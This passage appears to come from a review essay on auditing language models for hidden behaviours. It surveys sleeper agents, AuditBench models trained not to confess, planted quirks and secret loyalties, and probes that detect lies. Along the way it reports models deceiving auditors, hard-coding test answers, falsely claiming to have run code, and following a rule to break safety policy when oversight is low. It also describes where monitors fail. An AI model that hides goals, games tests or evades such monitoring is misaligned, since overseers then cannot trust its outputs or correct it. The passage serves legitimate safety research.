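However, the probe could flag a prompt but recovered none of the reasoning, so it didn't show what the model was about to do or why. Barez and colleagues defend this use of probes by arguing that a safety filter has to detect danger but doesn't need to reveal the mechanism behind it.

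The scratch-pads of the sleeper agents that kept them are the nearest thing to a gold trace. In them, the models wrote whether they were in training or in use, then what to do. An auditor could look for those two steps inside the model without a scratch-pad, and change the first to see whether the second changes too. Anthropic's note reports no such test.

### Finding a clue and naming the behaviour

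The sleeper agents and their probes are now dated, and the main model was only about as capable as Claude 2. More recent audits cover many more behaviours and compare several tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded if any guess was right.

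With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text. Tools that used hidden states did less well, and the logit lens and sparse autoencoders (which break hidden states into recognisable features) gave little benefit overall. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

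The agent often had a good clue but missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. But with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because features about regulation prompted the agent to ask about policy.

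Auditors do better when they know what kind of thing is hidden. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), the auditor knew what kind of secret the model held, such as a secret word or the user's gender. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders consistently helped, though less than writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model finish it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five techniques without access to hidden states detected nothing until the auditor knew whom the model favoured.

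Some tools can recover content as well as a warning. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the hidden states of twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. At positions where three models with different secrets had identical text, the descriptions named each model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8%, so the word must have come from the hidden states, not the prompt. But a secret word is a single fact, much like the final answer to a sum, and finding it doesn't show how the model chooses its hints.

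### A hidden rule with a known answer

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied a case between arithmetic and conduct. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy, and the rule might be to break it if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. Each case lists ten facts, of which only one to four matter.

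Some models learned only the decisions. Others also learned to give a reason after each decision, either the true rule or a false one. An auditor saw ten decisions and, in most conditions, one other source of information, then predicted the model's other decisions.

| What the auditor saw | Model gives no reasons | Model gives true reasons | Model gives false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
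| Plus the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

True reasons added about nine points, a rough measure of what an auditor loses when a model stops explaining its decisions. False reasons were slightly worse than no reasons. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact moved the decision, recovered about half of the nine-point gain. A simpler method, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each fact, added nearly three points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

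Zhong and colleagues also found that most of the tools failed because they picked up traces of the question instead of the computation, as probes on arithmetic did. The logit lens's scores mainly reflected which fact it was applied to. Whether that fact belonged to the rule explained only about 2% of the variation in those scores, compared with 56% for relevance patching.

Even relevance patching was better at finding the relevant facts than at recovering the whole rule. When the rule used four facts, no tool raised the auditor's prediction accuracy above 61%. These models also never had a scratch-pad, and they gave their reasons after deciding, so the experiment measures the value of an explanation rather than the value of the reasoning a model needs to reach a decision.

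### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Anthropic acknowledged that the prominent signal in its sleeper agents might be a by-product of planting the behaviour. Later evidence supports that worry. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models with planted behaviours to their originals. They ran each pair on ordinary web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. Even on the first few tokens, the average difference between the two models' hidden states pointed to the subject of the extra training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference decoded to words such as "culinary".

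An AI agent that used these differences identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models but gave a detailed account for only 30%, so the subject of a hidden behaviour was easier to find than its content. An agent limited to asking questions identified the broad purpose for 39% and gave a detailed account for 1%. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

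How a quirk is planted also affects how often it can be detected. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven different methods to train models to show the same quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, about equally often. Activation oracles, which read another model's hidden states, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time in students that had learned it from another model's answers.

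That result should worry anyone who audits distilled models. One possible reason is that a student learns from the teacher's normal-looking replies rather than from artificial training texts that leave detectable traces. A model trained on its own answers with the reasoning removed might be hard to inspect for the same reason. But these students had a different architecture from their teachers and had no scratch-pad removed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

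Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models from *Pando* and *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that training had damaged many of them, leaving some worse at ordinary conversation. Among the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76 across 19 models). Some of the poor results in *Pando* may therefore come from damaged models as well as weak tools.

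A few tests avoid the problem by using behaviours that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, gave a model blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let training adjust only a small share of the weights. If the model already has the behaviour, it should pick it up faster. They scored this as

R = behaviour after training a fraction of the weights ÷ behaviour after training all of them

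Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When 5% of the weights were trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had failed to find. Safety training may have made those two especially hard to learn, which would exaggerate the contrast. The method also worked on seven of the *AuditBench* models without the trigger. But the auditor has to suspect a behaviour first, and a high score confirms only that the behaviour is present.

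### What a coarse warning is worth

An auditor can act on a warning without reconstructing the model's reasoning. A human can review the flagged answer, or the developer can withhold it. A warning is especially useful when the text itself doesn't reveal a problem. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested two models that gave the same denial when one had a particular hidden goal and the other did not. With the written reasoning removed from the transcripts, their probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

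An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a more powerful probe on many more transcripts, about 163,000. Half contained a false statement, usually one that a reader could recognise as false from the transcript or general knowledge, and half were honest. The probe therefore hadn't simply learned to tell the two test models apart. The goals were still planted, though, and both models had a scratch-pad to begin with.

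Even good detectors raise many false alarms when lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 statements were lies, the probe would flag 94 lies and about 3,000 honest statements at the rates above, so only 3% of its warnings would be right. A warning would be a poor basis for accusing a model of lying, but a reviewer could find nearly all the lies by reading about 3,100 statements instead of 100,000.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms on neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the cases. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. A developer who can check only one neutral turn in a hundred would therefore miss about four cases in five, and would need the detection rate at that threshold to know this.
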